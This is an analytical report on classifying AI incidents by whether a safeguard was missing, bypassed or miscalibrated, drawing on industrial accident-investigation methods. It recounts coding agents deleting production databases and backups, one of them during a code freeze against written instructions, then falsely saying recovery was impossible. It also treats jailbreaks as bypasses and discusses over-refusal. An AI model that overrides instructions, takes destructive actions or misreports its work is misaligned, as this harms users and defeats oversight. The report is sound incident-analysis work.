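# Missing, bypassed or miscalibrated safeguards: sorting AI safety incidents by what went wrong with the protection

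## What a missing, bypassed or miscalibrated safeguard is

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, or a coding program might erase a company's customer records. In a near miss, someone or something prevents the harm just in time, as when an engineer notices the erasing command and cancels it. Researchers and regulators already record such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the existing ways of sorting them into those based on why an incident occurred and those based on what harm followed.

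One way to sort AI safety incidents is by the state of the safeguard that should have prevented the harm. A safeguard is anything meant to stop an AI system from causing a given harm. It is missing if none was in place, bypassed if it was working but a person or an AI system got around it, and miscalibrated if it checked the case and let it through because its criteria were wrong. This scheme is appealing because each category seems to have its own repair. It resembles barrier analysis, an older method of accident investigation in which investigators list the protections between a hazard and its victim and assess how each performed.

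Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes them, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition and the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" both require actual harm. The difference matters little when sorting incidents by safeguard, because a filter can fail in the same way whether or not harm results.

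### The main kinds of safeguard

Six kinds come up again and again:

- Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines certain requests. A user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model answers that it will not help.
- A filter checks text on its way into or out of the model. Many filters are classifiers, meaning models that score inputs or outputs for harmfulness and block or flag those above a threshold. A classifier might stop a message about culturing a pathogen before the main model receives it.
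- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which developers run an AI system so that it cannot affect outside systems. An agent that deletes every file in its sandbox has destroyed nothing that anyone needs.
- A monitor tracks what the system does and raises an alert, for instance when an agent starts copying password files.
- A human approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. The agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it.
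- A written rule is an instruction in a policy or a prompt, such as "do not email customers". It works only if whoever reads it complies.

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found several of these kinds of safeguard. Microsoft describes classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs, Magic lists refusal of harmful requests, and G42 combines automated detection with human review. The frameworks record what companies say they do, which may differ from what was running during an incident.

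### A simple model of the three categories

We can picture any of these safeguards as a rule that receives a description of a case and returns a verdict of allow or block. The description might be the text of a message for a filter, or the payment summary on the screen for a clerk. Safeguards sit at points along the path, which is the sequence of steps that led from the AI system to the harm.

A safeguard is missing if no rule against the harm was operating on the path. It is bypassed if the rule was operating but a person or an AI system took a path that avoided it, disabled it without authority, or falsified the description. It is miscalibrated if the description was accurate but the verdict was wrong.

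A safeguard is miscalibrated when it receives an accurate description of a case but reaches the wrong verdict. The error is a false negative if the safeguard lets a harmful case through and a false positive if it blocks a harmless one. When the safeguard is a model's own habit of declining, false positives are called over-refusal, the usual result of setting it too strictly. A classifier blocks whatever scores above a threshold, so raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both unless the scores separate harmful from harmless cases perfectly.

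Two of the borders between these categories are blurry, including the one between missing and bypassed safeguards. If somebody takes a path that avoids a safeguard, then no safeguard lay on that path, so the case also looks like a missing safeguard. The same problem arises in software security. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes "missing" protection from "insufficient" protection and from "ignored" protection, which the developer uses elsewhere in the product but has not applied on some code path. This report counts "ignored" protection as missing, because the builder left the gap. In a bypass, the actor had to leave the ordinary route to avoid the safeguard. The analyst can therefore ask whether the safeguard would have applied if the actor had stayed on that route. The safeguard was bypassed if it would have applied there, and missing if the ordinary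 route was unprotected too.

The other case that is hard to classify is the jailbreak, an input crafted to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a user disguises a dangerous request as something innocent and a classifier lets it pass. The safeguard was bypassed if the classifier would have blocked the plain version of the request, and miscalibrated if it would have allowed that too. Without this comparison, nearly every successful disguise could be called miscalibration, on the grounds that the classifier received the whole message and a better rule would have recognised the request. Applying the test requires running the plain version or having good grounds for guessing the result, and outsiders often can't do either.

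### Questions to ask of an incident

The definitions turn into a series of questions, which an analyst answers in order for one safeguard at a time.

1. What harm occurred or nearly occurred, and through what steps did the AI system contribute to it?
2. Which safeguard is the reference, and who holds that it ought to have existed?
3. Was that safeguard operating on the ordinary route for a case like this? If not, it was missing, unless someone had switched it off or it had broken down. If the sources do not settle the matter, the answer is "unknown" and the analyst stops here.
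4. Did a person or an AI system leave that route, or disable the safeguard without authority? If so, it was bypassed.
5. Did the safeguard receive an accurate description? If a person or an AI system falsified or disguised it, the safeguard was bypassed.
6. Was the verdict on an accurate description wrong? If so, the safeguard was miscalibrated.
7. Did the safeguard return the right verdict, with harm following anyway? Then none of the three labels fits.

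The third question includes "unknown" as an answer because news reports seldom list the protections that were running, and a reader can easily slip from "the article mentions no filter" to "there was no filter". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, records a guardrail as unknown, rather than absent, when the source doesn't mention it.

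The second question requires the most judgement. After any accident, an analyst can think of a protection that would have prevented it, so every incident would count as a missing-safeguard incident unless the analyst needs an independent basis for expecting that protection. The best basis is the operator's own prior commitment, such as a company's promise to provide human review. A legal duty or a technical standard is nearly as good. Next comes ordinary practice in the trade at the time, which is open to argument, and then what the affected person reasonably expected. The basis is weaker if nobody called for the protection until after the event, and an analyst who relies on it should mark the label as hindsight. The correct verdict in question six needs the same care, because a company, a regulator and a victim may disagree about whether a request deserved an answer.

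Two people may label the same event differently even when they answer the same questions about it. Researchers check for this by measuring coder agreement, which is how often independent people give the same incident the same label, usually corrected for chance agreement. Low agreement would mean that the labels depend more on the labeller than on the incident. The choice of reference safeguard is a likely source of disagreement, as the following case shows.

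### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the application's production (live) database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction from his screenshots: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

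Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. Masad's comment on the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, which is an organisation's own published account of what went wrong and what it changed.

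Many of the claims that circulated about the agent's motives deserve less trust. When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A language model's explanation of its own earlier action is just more generated text, and this agent was unreliable that day. It also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded, according to the posts collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Lemkin later described the application as a demo, but the deleted data were real, and the episode used up about 100 hours of work.

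According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the instruction was in a project file named replit.md, which required the agent to get explicit permission for any change and to show every proposed change before making it. If this instruction is the reference safeguard, it was bypassed, because it was in force and plainly covered the command, but the agent ran the command without asking.

Lemkin's own complaint, though, suggests that the safeguard was missing rather than bypassed. In posts of 20 July quoted by The Register, Lemkin complained that services such as Replit offer "no way to enforce a code freeze", and reported that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after an earlier post. SaaStr later said that enforcement was impossible within Replit's architecture. On this view, the instruction was a request, and Lemkin needed a freeze that the software itself would enforce. Calling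 the safeguard missing seems more useful, because someone who stops at "bypassed" may try to word the rule more forcefully. SaaStr had already tried that, with eleven warnings in capital letters by its own count.

The label is much easier to settle when the safeguard in question is the separation of test and live data. That separation was missing, because Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, and a command issued during development reached live records by the ordinary route. Hindsight is not the only reason to think the separation should have existed. SaaStr wrote that it had never imagined the databases were the same, and in a discussion on Replit's user forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, one reply described separate databases as the ideal and said that the platform did not directly allow for them. Replit (2025) came to agree, and in a post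 of 9 December it called separation "fundamental to safe software development" and observed that a person relying on an agent may not know why it matters. If users cannot be expected to know that they need a protection, their failure to ask for it cannot show that it was optional.

The approval step can be classed as bypassed or missing, depending on what the phrase refers to. The agent bypassed the written rule in replit.md that required approval, along with the freeze. But no mechanism appears to have been holding each command until somebody clicked a button, and in that sense the approval step was missing. Kumar and colleagues class the agent in this incident as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one.

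The incident could even fall into the third category, miscalibration. An agent's trained reluctance to run destructive commands is a kind of safeguard, and it was set too low if the agent had an accurate picture of the command and the database and went ahead anyway. But the only evidence of what the agent saw is its own statement that the database seemed empty. If that statement is true, the agent may have seen a wrong description of the database, and if it is false, nobody knows what the description was. An analyst should classify this case as "unknown".

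Replit's later changes follow the same division. It has since built both the database separation and a real approval step. Masad announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can inspect it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes the application, after the software has flagged any that could remove data and the user has approved them. Replit's response to the freeze complaint was weaker. Its changelog *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced Plan mode, in which the user can discuss and plan work with the agent before switching to another mode to carry it out. When Masad first promised such a mode, SaaStr doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

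One safeguard, restoring from a saved copy, did work. It could not prevent the deletion, but it limited the harm, and it belongs in the record even though none of the three labels applies to it. Backups gave less protection in a later incident. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a founder posting as lifeof_jer, describes a coding agent that deleted a production database and all of its volume-level backups with a single command to the hosting provider. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

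A label therefore applies to an incident together with one safeguard, and "the Replit incident was a case of a missing safeguard" is incomplete until somebody specifies which one. Anyone who needs a single label per incident, for a database column for example, needs a rule for choosing the safeguard. One option is to choose the safeguard that would have prevented the harm whatever the agent did, which in this case is the separation of the databases. The drawback is that this rule favours "missing", because some stronger barrier is nearly always conceivable and nearly always absent.

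### Cases the definitions leave unsettled

Sometimes a person with the authority to switch off a safeguard does so. According to Replit's documentation, for example, the production database opens as read-only, and the owner can turn on editing. If the owner does that and then deletes the wrong table, the safeguard wasn't bypassed, because bypass by disabling requires a lack of authority. The safeguard was missing at the moment of the deletion, but calling it missing hides the fact that a working protection existed and someone decided to turn it off. Whether that decision was reasonable is a separate question, and the remedy might be a time limit on the switch or a requirement that a second person consent. Authority can also be disputed, as when an employee has the password but not the permission.

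A safeguard can also break down, which differs from being missing, bypassed or miscalibrated. For example, a filter may crash when the surrounding software is built to let messages through if the filter does not answer. The filter was in place, no one avoided it, and it returned no verdict that could be right or wrong. A faulty sensor that supplies a false description is also a breakdown if no one intended to deceive. Part of the Replit case may be one too. An instruction to a language model depends on the model to carry it out, and models sometimes fail to follow instructions for no reason that anyone can identify. The evidence from July 2025 does not show whether the agent set out to get round the instruction, which would be a bypass, or simply failed to follow it, which would be a breakdown. This may be the most common ambiguity in incidents involving agents.

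Sometimes a monitor correctly flags an agent's behaviour, but nobody reads the alert until the damage is done. The monitor was not missing, bypassed or miscalibrated, since it was in place and its verdict was right. One way to classify such an incident is to treat the human response as a separate safeguard, which was missing if nobody had the job of reading alerts. Often, though, somebody did have the job but was getting too many false alarms to keep up. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a high volume of alerts burdens the people who must check them, and for that reason recommend tuning monitors to balance false positives against false negatives. In such a case the monitor was right about the alert that mattered but miscalibrated over the preceding month, which the definitions don't cover because they apply to one case at a time.

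Finally, a safeguard can cause harm by blocking too much. For example, a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug during an emergency, and a filter mistakes the question for a request about poisoning and blocks it. Under the model, the filter was miscalibrated, because the description was accurate and the filter still blocked a harmless case. But the case fits the scheme's starting point poorly, because the scheme looks for the safeguard that should have prevented the harm, and here the safeguard caused it. One could also say that a second protection was missing, such as a way for verified medical staff to override the filter, and both labels would be defensible. These events are also less likely to be recorded, because a refusal leaves no deleted database or dangerous text to report.

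## How accident investigators classify failed barriers

Accident investigators were sorting protections by what had gone wrong with them decades before anyone kept records of AI incidents. They call these protections barriers, and they distinguish missing barriers from ones that were present but did not help. If missing, bypassed and miscalibrated are sound categories, they should roughly match the labels that investigators in the nuclear and oil industries have used for years.

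### The Management Oversight and Risk Tree

According to the System Safety Development Center's *Barrier analysis*, an investigator has to consider a source of energy or some other dangerous condition, a person or object that it could reach (the target), and whatever keeps the two apart or ought to (the barrier). For example, the energy source could be a spinning grinding wheel, the target the operator's eyes, and the barrier safety glasses.

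The Center wrote that report to support the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, or MORT, a diagram of questions about an accident. William Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, developed it in the early 1970s with money from a predecessor of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Knox and Eicher (1992), in *MORT User's Manual*, count more than 1,500 basic items in the diagram and recommend colour-coding it. Every box starts out blue, meaning the investigator needs more information. The investigator colours it red on finding a deficiency and green on finding none, and leaves it blue if there isn't enough evidence to decide. Blue corresponds to the answer "unknown" in the questions about AI safeguards.

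The investigator looks for barriers in four places: on the source of energy, between the source and the target, on the target itself, and in any separation by time or distance. In each place, the investigator asks whether a barrier was possible, whether it worked as intended, and whether people used it. If people did not use it, the investigator asks whether anyone had provided it, and if they did, whether they used it properly. The answers fall into three main states: the barrier was absent, not used, or failed.

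MORT also has a separate branch for "assumed risks", which are risks that the proper level of management analysed and accepted. A manager cannot claim after an accident to have accepted a risk that nobody analysed. The three AI categories don't have a separate place for authorised decisions to go without a protection, and simply count them as missing safeguards. A record of AI incidents could distinguish these decisions by noting who accepted the lack of a safeguard, and on what analysis.

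### Swiss cheese and Tripod Beta

The best-known image of this way of thinking is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, introduced in 1990. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts close to the accident, such as a pilot's navigation error. Others are latent failures, which can lie dormant for months. For example, storing two similarly packaged drugs side by side in a pharmacy is a latent failure that may have no effect until somebody picks up the wrong box.

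DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard for investigating incidents at the department's sites, uses the same picture and explains how the holes arise. People can defeat a barrier, work can bypass it by an alternate path, or staff can disengage it, on purpose or by accident. Unforeseen conditions can make a barrier useless, and some barriers are themselves flawed. DOE adds that the holes move and change size over time, and that barriers can support or erode one another.

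Shell developed the Tripod Beta investigation method from research it funded in the 1980s and 1990s, some of which also contributed to Reason's model. The Energy Institute's *The Tripod Beta user guide* (2023) divides an investigation into three stages: what happened, which barriers should have prevented it, and why those barriers did not work. In the third stage, investigators trace the failure from the immediate human action back to the organisation that made the action likely.

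Tripod investigators use four labels for barriers. A missing barrier is one that best practice called for but the organisation never set up. A failed barrier should have worked but did not, like a seat belt that was left unfastened or had a faulty mechanism. An inadequate barrier worked as designed but could not prevent the harm, like a sound seat belt in a crash too violent for any belt. An effective barrier prevented the next event.

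### How the labels compare

Accident investigators no longer limit the word "barrier" to physical objects. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's remark that the barriers of a medieval castle were mostly physical, whereas modern defences also include event reporting and safety policies. In this sense, a chatbot's filter and a written rule for an AI agent are barriers, as a seat belt is. The table lists the labels side by side and adds two rows for cases that the three AI categories leave out.

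| State of the safeguard | MORT | DOE's 2024 standard | Tripod Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Not provided, or none possible | Missing | Missing |
| Bypassed | Provided but not used | Defeated, avoided by another path, or deliberately disengaged | Failed |
| Miscalibrated | Failed | Flawed in itself | Inadequate or failed |
| Broke down | Failed | Accidentally disengaged, or flawed in itself | Failed |
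| Worked | Adequate | – | Effective |

The match is closest for missing safeguards. Tripod Beta counts a barrier as missing only if best practice called for it, so an analyst must have some independent reason to expect the protection.

Bypassed safeguards fit industrial schemes less well. Tripod Beta classifies both the unfastened seat belt and the faulty mechanism as failed, although the first resembles a bypass and the second is a breakdown. DOE's list separates them better. Industrial schemes may have had little need for a category covering efforts to get past a protection, because most industrial hazards, such as electric current, involve nobody trying to defeat it. A person writing jailbreaks, by contrast, will keep trying new wordings until one gets through. DOE's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Volume II* (2012) does, however, list sabotage among the threats that an analyst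 should consider.

Of the three categories, miscalibration has the weakest counterpart in accident investigation. A seat belt holds or gives way without having to distinguish dangerous crashes from safe ones. The nearest industrial equivalent is equipment that responds to a reading, such as a relief valve set to open at too high a pressure. A Tripod investigator could call the valve inadequate, because it opened at its set pressure, or failed, because the setting was an error. DOE has a code for poor instrument calibration, but lists it under equipment problems and does not mention calibration when explaining how barriers fail. None of the labels in the table covers a barrier that does harm by stopping too much, as in over-refusal.

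### The worker who struck a 13.2 kV cable

DOE's 2024 standard illustrates barrier analysis with an accident in which an acting pipefitter struck a 13.2-kilovolt electrical cable while breaking up a floor with a jackhammer to make room for a sump, a pit that collects liquid. The standard gives no place or date, but the accident closely resembles one at Los Alamos National Laboratory on 17 January 1996. According to DOE's *Type A Accident Investigation Board report*, a 13.2-kilovolt cable in a basement there seriously injured a craft worker.

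The first of the three barriers DOE lists is the engineering drawings. The crew had only preliminary drawings, which did not show the cable, because nobody had obtained the as-built drawings that record what is in the ground. The preliminary drawings count as a breakdown, like a faulty sensor, because they were wrong but nobody had falsified them to deceive anyone. They do not count as miscalibrated, because that label requires an accurate description, and someone who concluded from these drawings that it was safe to dig would have reasoned correctly from a false one. If the analyst instead takes the as-built drawings as the reference safeguard, that safeguard was missing.

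The second barrier was a permit for indoor excavation, which would have given the site another chance to find the cable. Nobody applied for one because neither the pipefitters nor the planner knew it was required. DOE's 2012 handbook distinguishes work-as-planned, the job as management and the procedures describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people actually do it. The permit would be classified as bypassed if the standard is work-as-planned, which required one, and as missing if the standard is work-as-done, since permits played no part in how these workers did the job.

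The planned route seems the better choice, because otherwise a rule that people ignored for long enough would change from bypassed to missing without anyone repealing it. But "bypassed" then covers both people who had never heard of the safeguard and people who set out to avoid it. An analyst should record which applies.

The third barrier was personal protective equipment. DOE records that the worker did not elect to wear equipment suited to the risk, which sounds like a bypass. The reason DOE gives in the next column is that no hazard controls were required for jackhammering, which sounds like a missing safeguard. The second description is more convincing, because nobody had asked the worker to wear protection and nobody on the job knew about the cable.

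Under the strict definitions, the faulty drawings in this accident are a breakdown, the skipped permit is arguably a bypass, and the absent protective equipment is a missing safeguard. None of the three is a miscalibration, although the faulty drawings can look like one on a quick reading.

DOE's change analysis of the same accident, a worksheet that compares the job with a trouble-free one, contains a better candidate for a bypass. An environmental group that normally provided support and oversight had taken over the design role and removed the environment, safety and health review from the task. DOE writes that the established review process "was bypassed". But management had allowed the group to oversee construction, so the group may have had the authority to drop the review, in which case "bypassed" would be the wrong label.

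### Whether investigators agree

DOE has described this case in more than one way. Staffo (2016), in *DOE Accident Prevention and Investigation Program Update*, presented an earlier version of the table that listed only the drawings and the permit. Staffo, who managed the department's accident investigation programme, called the drawings incomplete, whereas the later version describes them as a barrier that was in place but failed. The two versions show that the number of failed barriers depends on which barriers someone decided to list. They do not measure disagreement between independent investigators, because they are successive versions of a teaching example.

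Studies that measure how often investigators agree on labels like these are hard to find. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on methods for analysing incidents, notes that few studies have compared the methods, and that the two exceptions it names, by Benner and by Munson, did not directly examine how well the models support causal analysis in practice. Researchers have tested agreement more often for HFACS, a scheme for coding human error in aviation that grew out of Reason's model, and their results vary. But HFACS covers people's errors and the conditions behind them, so even high agreement on its labels would not show that investigators agree on the state of a barrier.

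Indirect evidence suggests that investigators using MORT may judge the same item differently. Knox and Eicher concede that judging an item satisfactory or less than adequate is "partly subjective", although they count reducing bias among MORT's main functions. *NRI MORT User's Manual* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2009) describes how a project to translate the manual into Dutch became a revision of both the manual and the tree, because the translators spent so much effort working out what some of the English questions meant. The revision took two teams two years. If careful translators could not tell what a question meant, investigators in the field have probably answered it in different ways.

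### The systems-theory objection

The most developed criticism of barrier models comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She objects that these models treat an accident as a chain of events that some component should have broken, so investigators look for the component that failed. In complex systems, accidents also happen when every component does what its designers specified. In 2004 she proposed an alternative called the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

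One of Leveson's examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs behaved normally and the software met its written requirements. The harm came from the interaction between them, so an investigator who checks each part for a failure may miss the cause.

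Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as its controllers keep its behaviour within limits such as "nobody digs where there is a live cable". The controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators, arranged in levels. Each one gives instructions to the level below, receives information back, and acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, often because a controller's model no longer matches the actual process.

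Leveson also rejects the assumption that layers of protection are independent. The same budget cut or deadline can weaken all of them at once, while each still looks sound to an inspector who checks it alone. EZ-pdh's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help*, a training text, similarly criticizes models that present accidents as sequences. These models are easy to draw and understand, but they need strong links between cause and effect, which are often absent outside the mechanical part of an accident.

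STAMP sorts unsafe control actions into four types. DOE's account of the cable accident supplies examples of three.

| Type of unsafe control action | In the cable accident |
|---|---|
| A controller does not take an action that safety requires | Nobody analysed the hazards, obtained the permit or required protective equipment |
| A controller takes an action that creates a hazard | The environmental group approved work packages for a sump located above the cable |
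| A controller takes a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order | Approval to dig came before any check against up-to-date drawings |
| A controller stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long | No example |

The recoding makes the most difference to the drawings. STAMP treats them as part of the planners' understanding of the site, so the investigator asks why that understanding was wrong. DOE's change analysis found that people had altered the electrical system, but the drawings weren't updated because there was no channel for reporting field changes to the staff who maintained the drawings. A barrier table can record that the drawings were wrong, while STAMP directs the investigator to the missing channel, which would have kept causing errors in drawings for other jobs.

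STAMP's types overlap too. The approval of the work packages is in the second row because it created a hazard, but it could equally go in the third because it came too early. Leveson designed the types to help engineers find dangerous actions before an accident, and finding the same action twice does no harm for that purpose. Anyone counting incidents by type would have the same problem as with barriers.

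Applied to AI safeguards, STAMP's four types cover some of the cases that the three categories leave unsettled. A filter that blocks a nurse's urgent question about a dose creates a hazard by acting, and a person who reads a monitor's alert after the damage is done acts too late. But a missing filter and a badly set one fall under the same type, since in both cases nothing blocked the harmful message. A bypass has no type of its own, so the analyst would record it as a reason an instruction had no effect or a controller's picture of the system was false. The three categories keep these cases apart, which is useful if they need different repairs.

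### The hindsight objection

A barrier can also look missing only because an accident happened. Insulated gloves were not an obvious precaution for breaking up a floor until the jackhammer hit the cable, but afterwards they belong on any list of missing barriers. MORT is open to this criticism because Knox and Eicher treat the accident as prima facie evidence that the system was not ready to operate. If an accident is enough to show a deficiency, an investigator who looks for one will always find it.

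Investigators know the danger of hindsight well. The Energy Facility Contractors Operating Group (EFCOG) surveyed DOE sites about good practice in investigations and opened its findings with a warning from Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London. Hidden wrote that almost any human action or decision can look more flawed "in the misleading light of hindsight".

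The wording of the cable example shows hindsight bias. DOE faults the worker for not choosing equipment "commensurate for the risk", but only someone who knew about the cable could have judged the risk that way. The worksheet for change analysis has a similar weakness because it compares the accident with a "prior, ideal, or incident-free" situation. How people did the job the previous month is a fact independent of the accident, but an investigator who already knows the outcome may imagine an ideal job that includes exactly the missing precaution.

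Requiring an independent basis removes part of the hindsight problem. The permit has such a basis because the site required one before anybody was hurt. The gloves have one only if an electrical or construction standard called for them. Hindsight can still influence judgements about unwritten trade practice.

### Replies in defence of barrier methods

Investigators who use barrier analysis rarely rely on it alone. The DOE board that investigated the Los Alamos accident combined it with change analysis, fault trees, a study of the materials and several other techniques. DOE's summary of that investigation, *Type A Accident Investigation of the January 17, 1996, Electrical Accident* (1996), names site-wide weaknesses in safety management, and the failure to correct them, as the principal causes. Leveson wants investigators to reach this sort of conclusion, and barrier analysis did not prevent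 the board from doing so. DOE describes the method as most useful for structured processes in which people have placed barriers deliberately.

The two traditions have more in common than the dispute suggests. MORT contains a branch for inadequate controls next to the one for inadequate barriers. *Barrier Analysis Analysed in MORT Perspective* (Kingston, Nertney and colleagues, 2004) relates MORT's barrier analysis to the work of Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication. STAMP also draws on cybernetics. DOE's 2012 handbook has analysts check whether each barrier is independent of the others, so that one failure will not disable the rest. This check addresses the complaint about independence as far as a checklist can, but it would not have caught the Mars Polar Lander problem, which arose from the interaction between two parts that both worked.

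DOE offers a procedure for dealing with hindsight bias. Investigators watch how people do the work before reading the written instructions, because reading them first tends to make investigators see only departures from the rules. They list the barriers workers actually use, then compare that list with the barriers management believed were in place. Any barrier that appears only on management's list is a gap, whether or not there has been an accident. For AI systems, the equivalent would be to log which filters and approval steps run on an ordinary day and check the log against the company's published commitments.

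Defenders can also reply that barrier labels are prompts that keep investigators from overlooking anything. Knox and Eicher tell analysts not to worry about classifying a barrier's location correctly, provided they consider every barrier, and they think it better to ask the right question twice than to miss it. This is a good defence of barrier analysis, but a weaker one of a scheme that aims to sort AI incidents into categories and count them, because overlapping categories, though harmless in a checklist, cause incidents to be counted twice.

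Comparison with older schemes shows that the three categories are mostly coherent, provided the analyst applies them to one safeguard at a time and states whether the ordinary route means the planned one or the one people actually took. At least two more categories are needed, for safeguards that broke down and for risks that someone with authority accepted. Theory cannot establish how often each category occurs in AI incidents, and industrial figures would be a poor guide because pipefitters seldom try to defeat the protections around them, whereas some users of AI systems spend most of their effort trying to do so. An estimate has to come from records of actual AI incidents that describe the safeguards in enough detail to label them.

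## What incident databases and legal reports record about safeguards

An analyst can't tell whether a safeguard was missing, bypassed or miscalibrated without knowing which protections were running and what each did. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include this information. They draw mainly on news stories and other public reports, and outsiders usually learn about the harm before learning anything about a company's filters. Companies know more, and laws in the European Union and several American states require some of them to report serious incidents to governments, but those laws define an incident mostly by its harm.

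### The general databases

The AI Incident Database groups public reports of the same event into a single record. It has no required field for safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it hosts several optional taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

One classification scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. It also rates how autonomously the system acted. This rating helps a little in identifying missing safeguards, because a system that acted alone probably had no human approval step, although it may have bypassed one.

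Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of causes. An annotator records what the system was for (face recognition, say), what technique it used and what technical failure made it misbehave, and marks each label "known" or "potential". The failure label describes the AI system that did the harm, which is usually separate from the protections around it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, a GMF label might explain why the model produced the answer, but not whether a filter was in place to check it. The label describes a safeguard only when the AI system is itself one. If a moderation classifier deletes harmless posts because of a bias in its training data, the GMF label in effect describes a miscalibrated safeguard.

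The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles into events and codes each event for harm, severity, location and the people affected. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a benchmark for different countries and industries. The framework uses the OECD's harm-based definition of an incident, so an event can qualify regardless of the state of the safeguards.

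Editors compile the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by hand and code its entries for risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Kumar and colleagues point out that an entry in the OECD or AIAAIC collection may describe a safeguard in its text, but neither collection has a core field that requires this information.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology relabel records from the AI Incident Database for their AI Incident Tracker. They use seven risk domains with 24 subdomains, and three causal codes that record whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The code for intention doesn't separate bypassed safeguards from missing ones, even though most people who bypass a safeguard mean to. An incident in which someone tricks a well-guarded chatbot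 into writing malware gets the same three codes as one in which someone simply asks an unguarded chatbot to write it.

These labels don't distinguish a missing safeguard from a bypassed one. Someone labelling the Replit deletion could record that an AI agent destroyed a customer's data after deployment, and that this was tangible harm to property. The labels would be the same if Replit had kept test and live data apart and the agent had bypassed that separation.

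### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry partly to fill this gap. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate events. Merging duplicates left 487, all made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a web page that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. The registry's statistics exclude another 52 leads that failed this test.

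Every record has fields for a description of the guardrail, whether the agent or an attacker bypassed it, and what the company did afterwards. The curators sort the descriptions into eleven kinds of control and can assign several to one event. With complete entries, an analyst could label many missing and bypassed safeguards directly, but miscalibrated ones would be harder to label. A guardrail that was present and not bypassed might have given the wrong verdict, crashed, or raised a correct alert that nobody read.

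In 390 of the registry's 487 records (80 per cent), the source has no information about how any control performed. The curators code these records as unknown because the registry's rule is not to treat missing information as evidence that a safeguard was absent. Under the opposite rule, at least 80 per cent of the registry would count as missing safeguards, and a reader could conclude that agents mainly need protections that nobody has built yet.

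Other gaps make it harder to tell missing safeguards from bypassed ones. We can't judge whether an agent exceeded its permissions without knowing which tools it could use and what authority it had. The registry has no information on tool access for any of its records, and too few sources describe the agent's authority for the researchers to analyse it.

### How far the unknowns stretch a percentage

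Suppose the 97 records with a known outcome divide into 50 bypassed safeguards, 30 missing and 17 miscalibrated. These three numbers are invented, since Kumar and colleagues publish no such breakdown. A category's share is lowest if none of the 390 records with an unknown outcome belong to it, and highest if all of them do.

| Category | Known records (hypothetical) | Lowest share of all 487 | Highest share of all 487 |
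|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| Missing | 30 | 6% | 86% |
| Miscalibrated | 17 | 3% | 84% |

The share of bypassed safeguards is 50/487 if none of the 390 records with unknown outcomes involved a bypass, and 440/487 if all of them did. This gap of 80 percentage points depends only on the number of unknown outcomes, not on how the known records divide. Any of the three categories could be the most common. Narrowing the gap to 20 points would require about 390 known outcomes and 97 unknown ones, the reverse of the registry's current split.

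Of the 97 records with known outcomes, 50 (52 per cent) were bypasses. Bypasses are probably over-represented in this group compared with the whole registry, because a researcher who publishes a way past a guardrail will almost always describe the guardrail, whereas a customer who complains about lost files may never have known that one existed.

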